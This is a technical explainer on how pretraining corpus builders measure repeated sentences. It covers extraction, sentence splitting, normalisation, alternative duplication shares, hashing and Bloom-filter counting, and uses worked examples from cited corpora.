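# Repeated and near-duplicate sentences in language-model pretraining corpora: how to measure them and how common they are

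## What repeated sentences are and why corpus builders count them

A pretraining corpus is the text on which developers first train a large language model. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the task at that stage as predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word that the model reads as one unit. The largest corpora now hold trillions of tokens, and many of their sentences appear more than once. Each appearance is an occurrence, and a sentence with two or more occurrences is a recurring sentence. Some recurring sentences have over a million occurrences. Corpus builders, the people who collect and clean the text, count these repeats to decide how many copies to keep.

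Most of the text comes from the web, usually by way of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies public web pages in regular rounds and gives the copies away. Builders then add smaller collections of edited writing. The developers of *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a compact model for classifying and comparing texts, drew on fourteen sources for a corpus of about a trillion English tokens. Grouped by kind, the tokens divide like this:

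| Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 733 | 72.5% |
| Scientific papers | 77 | 7.6% |
| Educational and technical PDFs | 54 | 5.3% |
| Law | 22 | 2.2% |
| News | 10 | 1.0% |
| Books | 6 | 0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 0.4% |
| Code, mathematics, question-and-answer forums | 105 | 10.3% |

*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports similar proportions for a corpus six times the size. Of its 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% come from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. An average over a whole corpus is therefore close to an average over web pages. Even if every legal sentence in the *ModernELECTRA* corpus were a repeat, legal text would add only about two percentage points to the corpus-wide share of repeated sentences.

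### Where the repeats come from

Much repeated text on the web comes from scripts that fill in a template, a fixed sentence pattern in which only names, numbers or dates change. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four English datasets for repeats. In C4, a cleaned web corpus of 360 million documents, they found two pages that were nearly identical except that one urged readers to book a flight from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. They also found a 61-word passage about wedding decoration repeated word for word 61,036 times. It contains the phrase "in the field of that make you more inspired", where the gap after "of" looks like a slot that a script never filled.

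Boilerplate is standard text, such as menus, notices and licences, that accompanies the content of many documents. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), the most frequent document in the web corpus OSCAR is a forum notice telling visitors to register before they log in, which appears 1.8 million times. Every e-book file from Project Gutenberg, the free library of out-of-copyright books, also opens with a boilerplate preamble. *Removing Manually-Generated Boilerplate from Electronic Texts* (2007) reports that the preamble's wording is so stable that even the line breaks usually fall in the same places.

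News repeats because agencies supply the same story to many outlets. Lee and colleagues found two articles that differ only in their openings, where one has the dateline "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other has "(AP)", for the Associated Press. Wikipedia's articles on two categories of the Hum Awards, a Pakistani television prize, contain the same explanation that winners are listed first, in the coloured row. An editor presumably copied one article to start the other.

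Lawyers deliberately reuse wording. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Joint Handbook for the Presentation and Drafting of Acts* (2023) supplies standard wording for new legislation. Two EU regulations signed in Strasbourg on 8 June 2016 and 30 May 2018 both end with the statement that the regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

A match between two short sentences is weak evidence of copying, because thousands of people write sentences like "I don't know" independently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected samples of repeated text in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They found that the long repeats were more often whole templates, disclaimers or copied passages, while the short ones were a mixture that included titles and common phrases.

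Sentences also repeat because writers quote them. For example, linguists like to quote a sentence about repetition from Steven Pinker's *The Language Instinct* (1994). *Are most sentences unique?* (Ring, 2025) quotes it twice, in the abstract and in the introduction.

### The claim that almost every sentence is new

Pinker wrote that virtually everything a person says or understands is a "brand-new combination of words" that has never occurred before. He was summarising an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. A language has a finite number of words, but its rules can combine them into an unlimited number of sentences. People readily understand sentences they have never met, so they cannot be working from a memorised list. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have used this, along with other arguments, to suggest that humans are born with a faculty for language.

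A rough calculation suggests why long sentences rarely repeat by accident. If a writer has only ten reasonable choices for each word, there are 10^20 possible 20-word sentences, while a corpus of a trillion words can hold only about 50 billion sentences of that length. Two writers will therefore almost never produce the same one by coincidence. A three-word sentence has only a thousand possibilities, so accidental repeats are common. Lee and colleagues reasoned similarly when they chose to look for repeated runs of at least 50 tokens, because texts rarely share long wording unless one derives from the other or both quote a third.

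A notice with 1.8 million copies does not quite refute Pinker's claim, because he was writing about sentences that people compose, and a corpus also contains text that people and scripts have pasted. Somebody wrote the forum notice once, and software copied it. The counts from web corpora therefore mostly measure copying and are weak evidence of how often speakers invent new sentences. Collections that linguists have assembled for their own purposes are a fairer test. Ring, who ran such a test, found that the claim holds up better for writing than for conversation with young children.

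### Whole documents and single sentences

Repetition in a corpus happens at two scales, and the tools that deal with one of them mostly miss the other.

Whole documents are also repeated. Common Crawl revisits the same pages in many of its crawls, one article can appear at several URLs, and merged datasets can contain the same documents. For *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) pooled 194 sources, including three large collections derived from Common Crawl. Deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because those three collections overlapped.

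An exact duplicate is text identical to other text, character for character, after whatever clean-up the builder has specified. A program can find exact duplicates easily by computing a hash for each document, a short fixed-length number that depends on the text. Identical documents always get the same hash and different ones almost never do, so the program can compare hashes instead of full texts. Collisions, where different documents get the same hash, rarely matter in practice. *What's In My Big Data?* repeated its run over more than seven billion hashes with a different random seed, and none of the counts changed. A near-duplicate differs slightly from other text but is similar enough to meet a stated threshold on a stated measure of similarity. For example, copies of an article that appear under different sites' headers would usually be near-duplicates.

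Deduplication, the removal of some or all of the extra copies, can greatly shrink a large web crawl. *Olmo 3* reports having 38.7 billion web documents after a first round of filtering. Hashing removed 67% of them, and a search for near-duplicates removed 23% of the rest, leaving 9.8 billion. A search within those documents for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more then removed another 14% of the text. The number of documents fell only to 9.7 billion, because almost all of that repeated text was in documents that were otherwise different.

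If two 500-word articles share only a 30-word privacy notice, their hashes differ, since changing a single letter is enough to change a hash. Programs that look for near-duplicates typically compare the runs of consecutive words that two documents contain. With runs of five words, each article has 496, of which 26 come from the notice. The articles therefore share 26 of their 966 distinct runs, or under 3%, whereas the settings that *Olmo 3* adopted for its collection of PDFs target pairs that are at least 75% alike. Both articles stay in the corpus, and the notice stays on them and on every other page that carries it. Wang and colleagues point out that if builders lowered the threshold, they would start to throw away documents whose remaining text appears nowhere else.

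Wang and colleagues at Tencent measured how much sentence repetition remains after such filtering. They removed near-duplicate documents from a corpus, split the rest into sentences and counted how often each sentence occurred across the whole collection. Sentences that occurred exactly once made up 42.9% of the text by length. The other 57.1% was in repeated sentences, including 16.7% in sentences that occurred more than 20 times. These figures come from one corpus, and normalising the sentences before matching raises the count of repeats somewhat, but the remaining repetition is still substantial.

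Finer searches also miss repeated text. After removing repeated paragraphs, *MINT-1T* (2024) still found "Skip to content" and "Blog Archive" scattered through its web text and needed another pass to remove them. *Olmo 3* searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, so a lone repeated sentence was usually too short to be caught. Searching trillions of tokens at once also takes a lot of computation, so builders split a corpus into parts called shards and search each one separately. *Olmo 3* used 57 shards for its passage search, so a passage that appeared exactly once in each shard would have kept all 57 copies.

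### Why builders count, and what a figure depends on

Training on repeated text uses computation that could be spent on new text. It also makes a model more likely to reproduce its training text word for word, which is a problem when that text is private or under copyright. Some builders deliberately repeat good documents, but they want to choose which ones. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, gives this as a reason to deduplicate everything first, so that repetition becomes "a design choice, not an accident".

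Repeats also make test results less reliable. Developers test a model on text held back from training, but if the training data contains a copy of that text, a good score may only show that the model has memorized it. Lee and colleagues found that 14.4% of the held-back articles in RealNews, a news dataset, had a near-duplicate in the training portion. For C4, the figure was 4.6%. Zhao's team at Meta guarded against this by discarding the 2.3 million documents that shared a run of 13 words with any item in their benchmarks.

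Published figures for how much text repeats range from under 1% to over 70%. Every figure depends on the unit counted, the rule for matching two units, the denominator of the percentage, and the size of the corpus, and differences in these choices account for much of the spread.

Wang and colleagues found that 54.2% of the text in the same corpus occurred only once when they counted by lines, and 42.9% when they counted by sentences, since a line that holds several sentences matches another line only if all of them match. Counts also depend on how a sentence is defined. Lee and colleagues call their 61-word wedding passage a single sentence in their abstract, but it has a full stop after the 24th word, so a program that splits text at full stops would count two.

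The choice of matching rule can raise or lower the measured rate of repetition. Lee and colleagues applied two rules to LM1B, a dataset of 30 million single sentences from news commentary. Under a near-duplicate rule, 4.86% of the training sentences matched another in the training set, including a pair about a move to California that differ by little more than a comma. Under a rule that required 50 identical tokens in a row, only 0.76% of the tokens were in repeated text, largely because 90% of the entries are shorter than 50 tokens and so could not match. On RealNews, which contains full-length articles, the near-duplicate rule gave the lower figure, matching 13.63% of documents, while the 50-token rule matched 19.4% of tokens.

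The same counts can give different duplication percentages, depending on what is measured. The Pile is an older corpus of 210.6 million documents, whose builders deliberately included some sources more than once. *What's In My Big Data?* found that 139 million of those documents have at least one exact copy in the corpus, and that they fall into 64.6 million groups of identical text. So 66% of the documents have a copy, and keeping only one from each group would remove 35% of the documents. Of the distinct texts, 47% occur more than once.

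The percentage of repeated sentences measured in a small corpus is likely to be too low for a larger one, even when both contain the same kind of writing. A sentence that occurs about once in every ten million will, if it appears at all in a corpus of a million sentences, nearly always appear only once, but it will occur about a hundred times in a corpus of a billion. Ring raises the possibility of the same effect in his own, much smaller collections.

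## Preparing the text and choosing which share to report

To count repeated sentences, a program has to extract plain text from web pages, PDFs or scanned books, split it into sentences, and apply a rule for deciding when two sentences are the same. Each step affects the counts, and the same change can raise one percentage and leave another almost unchanged.

### Four shares from three counts

Luís, Cardoso and colleagues (2023), in *NSOAMT*, wanted to translate documents by looking sentences up. If writers reuse enough sentences, volunteers could translate the common ones once, and a program could fetch those translations whenever the sentences came up again. To measure reuse, the team loaded 1.15 billion English sentences into a database. They explain their counts with a four-line text whose first and last lines are both "When parrots do it, it's parroting." The two lines in between say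 that it's imitation when children do it and AI when computers do it.

The text has four sentences, counting repeats, so S = 4. It has three distinct sentences, so D = 3. Two of those, the ones about children and computers, occur exactly once, so U = 2. These counts give four different shares, and the last column of the table gives the corresponding shares for the team's largest source, 1.5 million scientific papers from the open archive arXiv.

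| Share | Formula | Parrot text | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring share | (D − U) / D | 1/3 = 33.3% | 3.4% |
| Surplus share | (S − D) / S | 1/4 = 25% | 26.9% |
| Repeated-occurrence share | (S − U) / S | 2/4 = 50% | 29.3% |
| Length-weighted share | characters in recurring sentences / all characters | 70/136 = 51.5% | needs sentence lengths |

The papers date from February 2008 to December 2021. They contain S = 761,978,703 occurrences, D = 557,332,655 distinct sentences and U = 538,418,157 single-occurrence sentences. The D − U = 18.9 million recurring sentences have 223.6 million occurrences, an average of about 12 each, so they make up 3.4% of distinct sentences but 29.3% of occurrences. The recurring share counts each recurring sentence once, while the surplus and repeated-occurrence shares count its copies.

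The recurring share is the fraction of distinct sentences in a corpus that appear more than once. The surplus share is the fraction of all sentence occurrences that the builder would remove by keeping one copy of each sentence, so it is the right share for estimating savings. The repeated-occurrence share is the chance that a sentence picked at random from the corpus has a copy elsewhere in it. Models train on tokens, though, and a three-word sentence has far fewer of them than a forty-word one, so the length-weighted share best measures how much of the training text lies in recurring sentences. The average sentence in the arXiv corpus has about 106 characters. If the recurring ones averaged only 40, they would make up about 11% of the text, despite being 29.3% of the occurrences.

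When anything repeats, the surplus share is always smaller than the repeated-occurrence share, because it excludes the one copy of each recurring sentence that is kept. In the arXiv corpus, those kept copies are 2.5% of all occurrences. The repeated-occurrence share is at most double the surplus share, and it is exactly double when every recurring sentence occurs twice, as in the parrot text. So if a corpus has a repeated-occurrence share of 30%, deleting the extra copies would remove between 15% and 30% of all sentences in the corpus.

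The recurring share is a poor measure of how much of a corpus a store of translations would cover. Luís and colleagues used it to judge their project. They had 80 billion characters and, by fitting a logarithmic curve to the share's growth, estimated that they would need about 38 trillion for it to reach 5%, so they concluded that the approach was impractical. But by their own counts, translating 18.9 million sentences would cover 29.3% of the sentences in the corpus.

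That figure also gives a rough forecast for new papers. By a standard estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next item drawn from a source is new is about the number of items seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. Here that is U / S, or 70.7%, so about 29% of the sentences in a new paper would already be in the database. The real share is probably lower, because the estimate assumes independent draws, and a running title that appears on every page of one paper counts as a repeat without helping to translate any other paper. Translating 18.9 million sentences would also be a lot of work for volunteers, so the team may have been right to give up, but the 3.4% figure makes the case for the project look weaker than it is.

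### Extracting plain text

Text is hard to extract from a PDF because the file records where pieces of text sit on the page, but often not which pieces belong to the same sentence. arXiv prints a stamp up the left margin of each paper's first page, with the paper's identifier, subject category and date. In one example from Luís and colleagues, their extraction program read this stamp backwards, one letter at a time. The sentence splitter then cut it at the full stops inside the category, cs.LG, and the identifier. The last of the resulting "sentences" starts with "2 0 7 1 : v i X r a", which is "arXiv:1702" in reverse, and runs on through the paper's title and authors to the heading "Abstract".

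Garbled text like this is nearly always different from paper to paper, so it adds to both D and U and lowers the recurring share. The team also found "sentences" of 2,704 bytes or more, which were too long for their database to index normally. They kept these, although run-together passages that long will almost never match anything except copies of the same document.

Other extraction errors create repeats. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) removed 434 million page numbers and 273 million lines of running headers and footers from 983,003 scanned Harvard Library volumes. Together, these equal about a tenth of the 7.1 billion sentences left after cleaning. A chapter title printed at the top of every page would count as a recurring sentence. If it interrupts a sentence that runs over the page, it also prevents that sentence from matching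 the same sentence in another edition. To find headers and footers, the program checked the top and bottom five lines of each page and deleted a line when it found at least three near-identical copies within five pages.

Hyphens at the ends of lines cause a similar problem, since two printings of the same book rarely break their lines at the same words. For each one, the Harvard team's program picked the most likely of three options: joining the two halves, keeping the hyphen, or keeping the hyphen with a space after it. It based the choice on how often letter sequences occur in the language and in that book, and it joined the halves about 89% of the time. Deleting every line-end hyphen, as many builders do, would have gone wrong in roughly one case in ten, for example by turning "mother-in-law" into "mother-inlaw".

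Tables cause worse problems. In a business manual called *The American Ready Reckoner*, which has a multiplication table on almost every page, the software that read the scans put each cell on its own line, and the page-number rule then deleted an average of 8.7 "page numbers" per page. The tables that remained produced false repeats. When Lowry-Duda and colleagues searched for near-duplicate paragraphs, the largest groups after two versions of a notice about library fines were rows of "Do. Do. Do.", short for "ditto", including one group with 16,954 copies. A count of repeated sentences would be affected even more if the splitter treated every "Do." as a sentence.

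Different extraction programs also give different text from the same file. *BriefMe* (2025), a collection of American legal briefs, tried three programs, and even the best one often put extra spaces inside words. One stray space is enough to stop two sentences from matching exactly. A test in *CroissantMiner* (2026) included a 2009 technical report with an old kind of font. One program turned the report's letters into other symbols under its default settings but read them correctly with another of its components.

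Damaged files produce the largest differences between extraction programs. Common Crawl used to cut off any file at one mebibyte, about a million bytes. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, recreated these truncated files for 1.2 million PDFs and ran two widely used programs on them. One recovered 11.4% of the text and the other 1.4%. On the complete PDFs, the two programs agreed to within 1.7%. Even S, the number of sentences, can therefore depend heavily on the extraction program when many files are incomplete.

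### Splitting text into sentences

A program that ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a space will wrongly split "Dr. Smith". NLTK, a free Python toolkit that Ring and Luís's team both used, includes a sentence splitter called Punkt. It learns from a body of text which words usually have a full stop because they are abbreviations. Luís's team found that the default version did not always work well on scientific papers, but they used it for every source so that the errors would be consistent.

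A program that cuts a passage in the wrong place will normally cut every copy in the same place, so the copies still match, but wrong cuts can also make different sentences appear to match. In the citation *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, 159 F.2d 169 (2d Cir. 1947), a careless splitter would cut wherever a full stop is followed by a space, including after "v". This would produce the fragment "United States v.", which would recur in a very large number of federal cases. *Precise Legal Sentence Boundary Detection for Retrieval at Scale* (Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito, 2025) gives the example of a contract clause on annual bonuses that standard software cuts after "Sec. 4.3", in the middle of a reference to Sec. 4.3(c). Two contracts that calculate bonuses under the same section but set different limits would then share a "sentence", though no complete sentence in them matches.

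Bommarito and his co-authors compared several sentence splitters on legal documents in which annotators had marked 197,000 sentence boundaries. Precision is the share of a splitter's cuts that fall at real boundaries, recall is the share of real boundaries it finds, and F1 combines the two. They report recall for only some of the splitters, but it can be calculated for the others from precision and F1.

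| Splitter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| NUPunkt (built for law) | 91% | 60% |
| CharBoundary, large version (built for law) | 76% | 80% |
| spaCy, small version | 65% | 67% |
| NLTK Punkt | 62% | 82% |
| pySBD | 59% | 91% |

The paper recommends NUPunkt where wrong cuts would cause serious problems. NUPunkt knows more than 4,000 legal abbreviations, and its 91% precision is a large improvement on the general tools. For counting repeats, though, recall matters just as much. A missed boundary joins two sentences, and if a standard clause is joined to a sentence that occurs nowhere else, the clause will not match its copies. So NUPunkt would probably understate repetition in legal text, whereas NLTK, which makes nearly four wrong cuts in ten, would tend to overstate it by creating fragments. Luís and colleagues also used NLTK's default splitter on European Union legislation, so their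 figures for law probably include some fragments.

A splitter written for one kind of document can do better. *It Depends on the Task* (2026) describes rules for Dutch court decisions that handle legal abbreviations, numbered lists and irregular formatting. The rules split 100 decisions into 8,461 units, and the researchers removed 70 of them (0.83%) as too malformed to keep. The rate of wrongly placed cuts may be higher, because this figure includes only the failures they could detect.

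Headings and lists often have no full stop. The splitter in *ReGround* (2026), a project on academic peer review, does not split after abbreviations such as "Fig." and "Sec.", but it forces a break at paragraph ends, list items and headings, and after the colon in a heading like "Strengths:". Breaking at the colon is sensible for finding sentences, but it makes "Strengths:" a separate unit that will recur in thousands of reviews. A splitter without this rule would attach the word to the text that follows, and the count would miss the repetition.

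A sentence splitter that adapts to each document can split the same text inconsistently. Lowry-Duda and colleagues retrained theirs on each book and found that this improved the results, especially in books with many abbreviations. But the splitter could then treat "Col." as an abbreviation in one book and as the end of a sentence in another, and so split the same quotation differently. They avoided much of this risk by comparing whole paragraphs with a method that tolerates small differences.

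### Short and broken sentences

Having split the text, researchers often discard the sentences that look useless, and their rules for this differ widely:

- For *Variation of sentence length across time and genre* (2025), a study of over nineteen million sentences, the researchers removed every one-word sentence, because the numbering at the start of chapters and articles kept turning up as sentences.
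- The sentences in *RATIO* (2026), which come from scientific papers, all have at least 35 characters.
- *Small Language Models Offer Significant Potential for Science Community* (2025) uses 76.9 million sentences from papers, all between 10 and 256 words long.

Every line of the parrot text has six words, so a ten-word minimum deletes all of it. A 35-character minimum deletes only the line about computers, which has 30 characters, and raises the recurring share from 33% to 50%. In a real corpus, though, a length minimum usually lowers the measured repetition, because short sentences are the most likely to recur by chance. It affects the shares that count occurrences more than the length-weighted share, in which short sentences have little weight.

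Wang and colleagues join each short piece to the text that follows it until the combined piece reaches a minimum length. This keeps the document complete, but a repeated "Read more" link will match other copies only if the text after it is also the same.

Filters for broken sentences are riskier than length limits. Luís and colleagues tried one after deciding that better PDF extraction was a "never-ending battle". They ran the arXiv sentences through LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, and recounted only the sentences that passed. Subtracting these counts from the full counts gives the figures for the rejected sentences.

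| | All sentences | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, occurrences | 761,978,703 | 387,476,668 | 374,502,035 |
| D, distinct sentences | 557,332,655 | 262,628,255 | 294,704,400 |
| U, single-occurrence sentences | 538,418,157 | 249,014,417 | 289,403,740 |
| Recurring share | 3.39% | 5.18% | 1.80% |
| Surplus share | 26.9% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Repeated-occurrence share | 29.3% | 35.7% | 22.7% |

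The checker rejected 53% of the distinct sentences. The recurring share rose from 3.39% to 5.18% because the checker rejected 54% of the single-occurrence sentences but only 28% of the recurring ones. This fits the idea that garbled text is usually different every time. The 5.3 million recurring sentences that it rejected occur about 16 times each, compared with 10 for those that passed. Some of these rejected recurring sentences may be page furniture that the extraction program repeatedly garbled in the same way.

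Both 5.18% and 3.39% are subject to error. Luís and colleagues point out that a sentence can pass a grammar check without being normal English. A checker can also reject good sentences, for example because they contain formulas or rare technical terms, and they do not report how many of the rejected sentences were sound. That number can be large, as it was for one rule in a filter for garbled text in scanned Tamil books. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes how two of the team read a sample of the filter's decisions and found that 37 of the 41 passages rejected by that rule were usable. The rule had looked safe because the team had checked only how rarely it rejected clean text. The team now reads a sample of what a filter removes before trusting it, and anyone who filters sentences before counting repeats should probably do the same.

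### Deciding when two sentences are the same

Luís and colleagues counted without any normalisation, so two sentences matched only if even their punctuation and inner spaces were the same. This simple rule can miss duplicates that look identical on the page, because an é can be stored as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent mark. For the published text of the Harvard books, Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a light clean-up that removes invisible differences like this one. They used a heavier clean-up only for comparison, turning curly quotation marks into straight ones and line breaks into spaces. When they searched for duplicate paragraphs, they lower-cased the text too.

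Ring lower-cased everything and removed the punctuation because he was comparing writing with speech, which has neither capitals nor punctuation. Builders of web corpora often also replace numbers with a placeholder. *CCNet* (2019), an early system for cleaning Common Crawl, did this as well as lower-casing the text and removing punctuation and accents. Under those rules, duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot of the web.

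Suppose that a corpus consists of three notices: "Page updated 3 May 2021.", "page updated 3 May 2021" and "Page updated 14 May 2022."

| Rule | Distinct sentences | Recurring share | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| Numbers also replaced | 1 | 100% | 67% |

Replacing numbers merges sentences generated from the same template that differ only in their numbers, which is usually what a corpus builder wants for web text. It does not merge sentences that differ in names, such as those on the travel pages that differ only in their cities. It can also merge sentences that differ in an important number, such as the size of a fine. Wang and colleagues replace numbers in ordinary text but leave code unchanged, because two lines of code that differ in a constant may do different things.

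A looser rule can only merge sentences, so it cannot increase D or U, and therefore cannot lower the surplus share or the repeated-occurrence share. It can lower the recurring share, however. If a corpus has one single-occurrence sentence and two distinct recurring ones, its recurring share is 67%, and merging the two recurring sentences lowers it to 50%. A builder can therefore use the surplus share, rather than the recurring share, to see how much more a rule catches.

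There is little direct evidence on how many more repeats each rule finds. Luís and colleagues tried removing punctuation and digits and marking dates, but found the improvements too small to report and gave no numbers. Their sources were papers, laws, books and Wikipedia, which presumably contain fewer filled-in templates than the web does. Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025), in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, compared three rules on web text in English, Sinhala and Tamil. The rules treated sentences as repeats if they were identical, identical after removing numbers, or identical after removing numbers and punctuation. They used each rule to select training sentences for translation systems, then measured the systems' quality. The looser rules helped in most cases, which suggests that they caught real redundancy, but translation scores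 don't measure how many more repeats they found.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested the removal of repeated lines on 20 trillion tokens of web text from which the developers had already removed near-duplicate documents within each crawl. Keeping one copy of each repeated line removed 77.8% of the tokens. Another version, which looked for runs of three repeated lines and treated every number as 0, removed 80.9%. Three lines in a row should match less often than one, so the treatment of numbers probably accounts for the increase, although the test changed both at once. A third version ignored lines of under ten words, which should reduce the amount removed, but it removed 85% because it also dropped any document left with fewer than three sentences.

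### What to publish with the figure

If a paper publishes S, D and U, readers can calculate three of the four shares. The fourth, the length-weighted share, also requires the number of characters or tokens in recurring sentences. It is worth reporting because a small fraction of the documents can contain much of a corpus's text. In the 7.9 million PDFs that Foppiano studied, 3% of the documents with any text contained half the tokens, and he recommends reporting every statistic both by document and by token.

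A percentage can be impossible to interpret without the counts or a formula. Ring reports that in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American prose, an average of 4.3% of sentences are duplicates within their own text, but only 2.2% are duplicates within the whole corpus. He doesn't give the formula for either figure, but they were probably calculated differently, because a sentence that recurs within one text also recurs within the corpus.

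A report of the recurring share should also give the size of the corpus. Using the same software throughout, Luís and colleagues found a share of 2.97% for arXiv papers from 2020 alone, 3.29% for those from 2016 to 2020, and 3.39% for the whole collection.

Readers also need to know how the sentences came about. That means the extraction program, the splitter, any filter and how much it removed, the normalisation, and whether the program looked for matches across the whole corpus or only within each shard or text. For the arXiv corpus, all of this fits in a short paragraph:

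The corpus contains 1,511,891 arXiv papers from February 2008 to December 2021, with 80.4 billion characters in total. pdfminer.six extracted the text from PDF, and NLTK's default splitter divided it into sentences. The text was not filtered or normalised, and sentences were matched across all papers. Of the 761,978,703 sentences (S), 557,332,655 are distinct (D), and 538,418,157 of those occur only once (U). The recurring share, the fraction of distinct sentences that occur more than once, is 3.4%. The surplus share, the fraction of all sentences that are extra copies beyond the first, is 26.9%. The repeated-occurrence share, the fraction of all sentences that have at least one other copy, is 29.3%.

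## Counting exact repeats across a whole corpus

Comparing each of Luís's 1.15 billion sentences with every other one would take about 6.6 × 10^17 comparisons, or 21 years at a billion per second. Builders avoid this by arranging the text so that identical passages end up next to each other. They can group sentences by their hashes or sort every position in the text into a suffix array, which takes more storage but also finds repeats that begin or end in the middle of a sentence.

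### Hash, group, count and join

Wang and colleagues count repeats by hashing, and their procedure is the standard one:

1. A program splits each document into sentences, normalises a copy of each sentence and computes the copy's hash. It saves a short record with the hash, the document's identifier, and the sentence's position and length. The original text stays as it was.
2. The program sends each record to one of many machines, and the hash determines which one. With 1,000 machines, the last three digits of the hash could be the machine's number, so records with equal hashes always arrive at the same machine.
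3. Each machine sorts its records by hash, which puts the copies of a sentence together, and counts the records in each group.
4. The program adds up the machines' results. S is the number of records, D is the number of groups, and U is the number of groups with only one record. The lengths in the other groups give the length-weighted share.
5. The program attaches each group's count to its records and sorts them by document and position. Every document is then a list of sentences with a count beside each one.

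Suppose the four lines of the parrot text get the hashes 58, 14, 73 and 58. In sorted order these are 14, 58, 58 and 73. They form three groups, two with a single record, so S = 4, D = 3 and U = 2, as before.

Step 2 makes the count exact. The machines divide the sentences by hash, so all copies of a sentence are on one machine and the totals for D and U add up correctly. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for cleaning and organising Chinese web text, uses the same idea to remove identical documents from a single Common Crawl crawl. It writes each document's hash and location into one of many files, or buckets, chosen by the hash, and then processes the buckets separately. Only one bucket at a time has to fit in memory, so even a single machine can count a large corpus this way.

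Anyone who wants only the four shares can skip step 5. A corpus builder needs it because the position of a repeated sentence helps identify what it is. Ten repeated sentences in a row at the bottom of a page are probably template text, while one in the middle of an article may be a quotation.

The hashes also save memory. *What's In My Big Data?* estimates that finding duplicate documents in C4 by comparing their full text would take over 800 GB of memory. The documents' hashes, at 16 bytes each, take up less than 6 GB.

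Corpus builders who only want to delete duplicates sometimes work in two passes, but this method would give wrong counts of repeats. *Olmo 3* describes removing identical documents first within each of 104 Common Crawl crawls and then across all of them. If sentences were counted this way, the first pass would reduce a sentence that occurs five times in one crawl and nowhere else to one copy, and the second pass would count it as occurring once. To get U right, the program has to keep the count of five for the second pass.

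### How often hashes collide

If two different sentences have the same hash, the program counts them as a repeat. A corpus with n distinct sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them. If the hash is b bits long and spreads texts evenly, each pair has a 1 in 2^b chance of sharing a hash, so the expected number of pairs wrongly counted as repeats is about n²/2^(b+1).

| Distinct sentences | 32-bit hash | 64-bit hash | 128-bit hash |
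|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 billion | 154 million | 0.04 | 2 × 10^−21 |
| 1 trillion | 116 trillion | 27,000 | 1.5 × 10^−15 |

Even if every sentence Luís's team loaded were distinct, 64-bit hashes would most likely produce no collisions. With a trillion distinct sentences, the 27,000 false pairs would affect about 54,000 sentences, or one in 18 million, too few to change any of the shares. A 32-bit hash is too short even for the smaller corpus, where nearly one distinct sentence in four would collide with another.

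Hash collisions matter more when builders delete repeats, because a false match can remove a sentence that occurs nowhere else. *Olmo 3* and Gan's team use 128-bit hashes, which make a collision practically impossible. A 128-bit hash adds eight bytes to each record compared with a 64-bit hash, or 8 TB for a trillion sentences.

### Counting in less memory

Even the hashes can take up too much memory, especially when a program counts every run of ten words, since a corpus has nearly as many of those runs as it has words. Builders then use data structures that need less memory but sometimes give wrong answers.

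In a count table with a fixed number of slots, the program uses each item's hash to choose a slot and adds one to the number there. When different items share a slot, their counts add together, so a count can be too high but never too low. *What's In My Big Data?* uses compressed counts of this general kind to find the most common ten-word runs, and notes that a larger table gives more accurate counts. Errors matter little when finding the most common runs. The top run in C4, ten question marks, occurs nine million times, so a few extra counts would not change its rank.

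Collisions matter much more for the recurring share, which depends on telling one occurrence from two. Suppose a program counted the arXiv sentences from the previous section in a 2.5 GB table with 10 billion slots, each with two bits, enough to record "never", "once" or "more than once". About 5.4% of the 538 million single-occurrence sentences would share a slot with another sentence, so 29 million of them would look like repeats. That is more than the 18.9 million sentences that really recur, and the measured recurring share would be 8.6% instead of 3.4%.

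A Bloom filter makes better use of the same memory. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each sentence, the program computes several hashes, each of which points to one bit, and sets those bits to 1. If all of a sentence's bits are already 1, the program treats it as a repeat. Suppose "We use cookies." sets bits 2, 7 and 11. When the same sentence comes up again, the program finds all three bits set and reports a repeat. "Read more." points to bits 2, 5 and 11. Bit 5 is still 0, so the sentence must be new, and the program sets bit 5. If "All rights reserved." then points to bits 5, 7 and 11, the program will report a repeat, although the sentence has never come up before.

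The filter therefore makes false positives but never misses a real repeat. A well-tuned filter needs about 1.44 × log2(1/p) bits per distinct sentence for a false-positive rate of p, or 9.6 bits for 1% and 14.4 bits for 0.1%. *Data Portraits* (2023) describes a filter that records passages from the Pile so that people can check whether the corpus contains a given text. The researchers aimed for a rate of 0.1% and measured 0.07% on text that was mostly new to the corpus. They calculated that a 1% rate would need 18 GB and a 0.01% rate 36 GB, so reducing false positives a hundredfold only doubles the filter's size.

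A single filter gives D, the number of sentences it reports as new, and therefore the surplus share. To get the recurring share, a program can pass the sentences reported as repeats through a second filter, which reports D − U of them as new. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first filter would take about 1 GB for the arXiv sentences and raise their recurring share from 3.4% to at most 3.5%. At a rate of 1%, the share could reach 4.4%.

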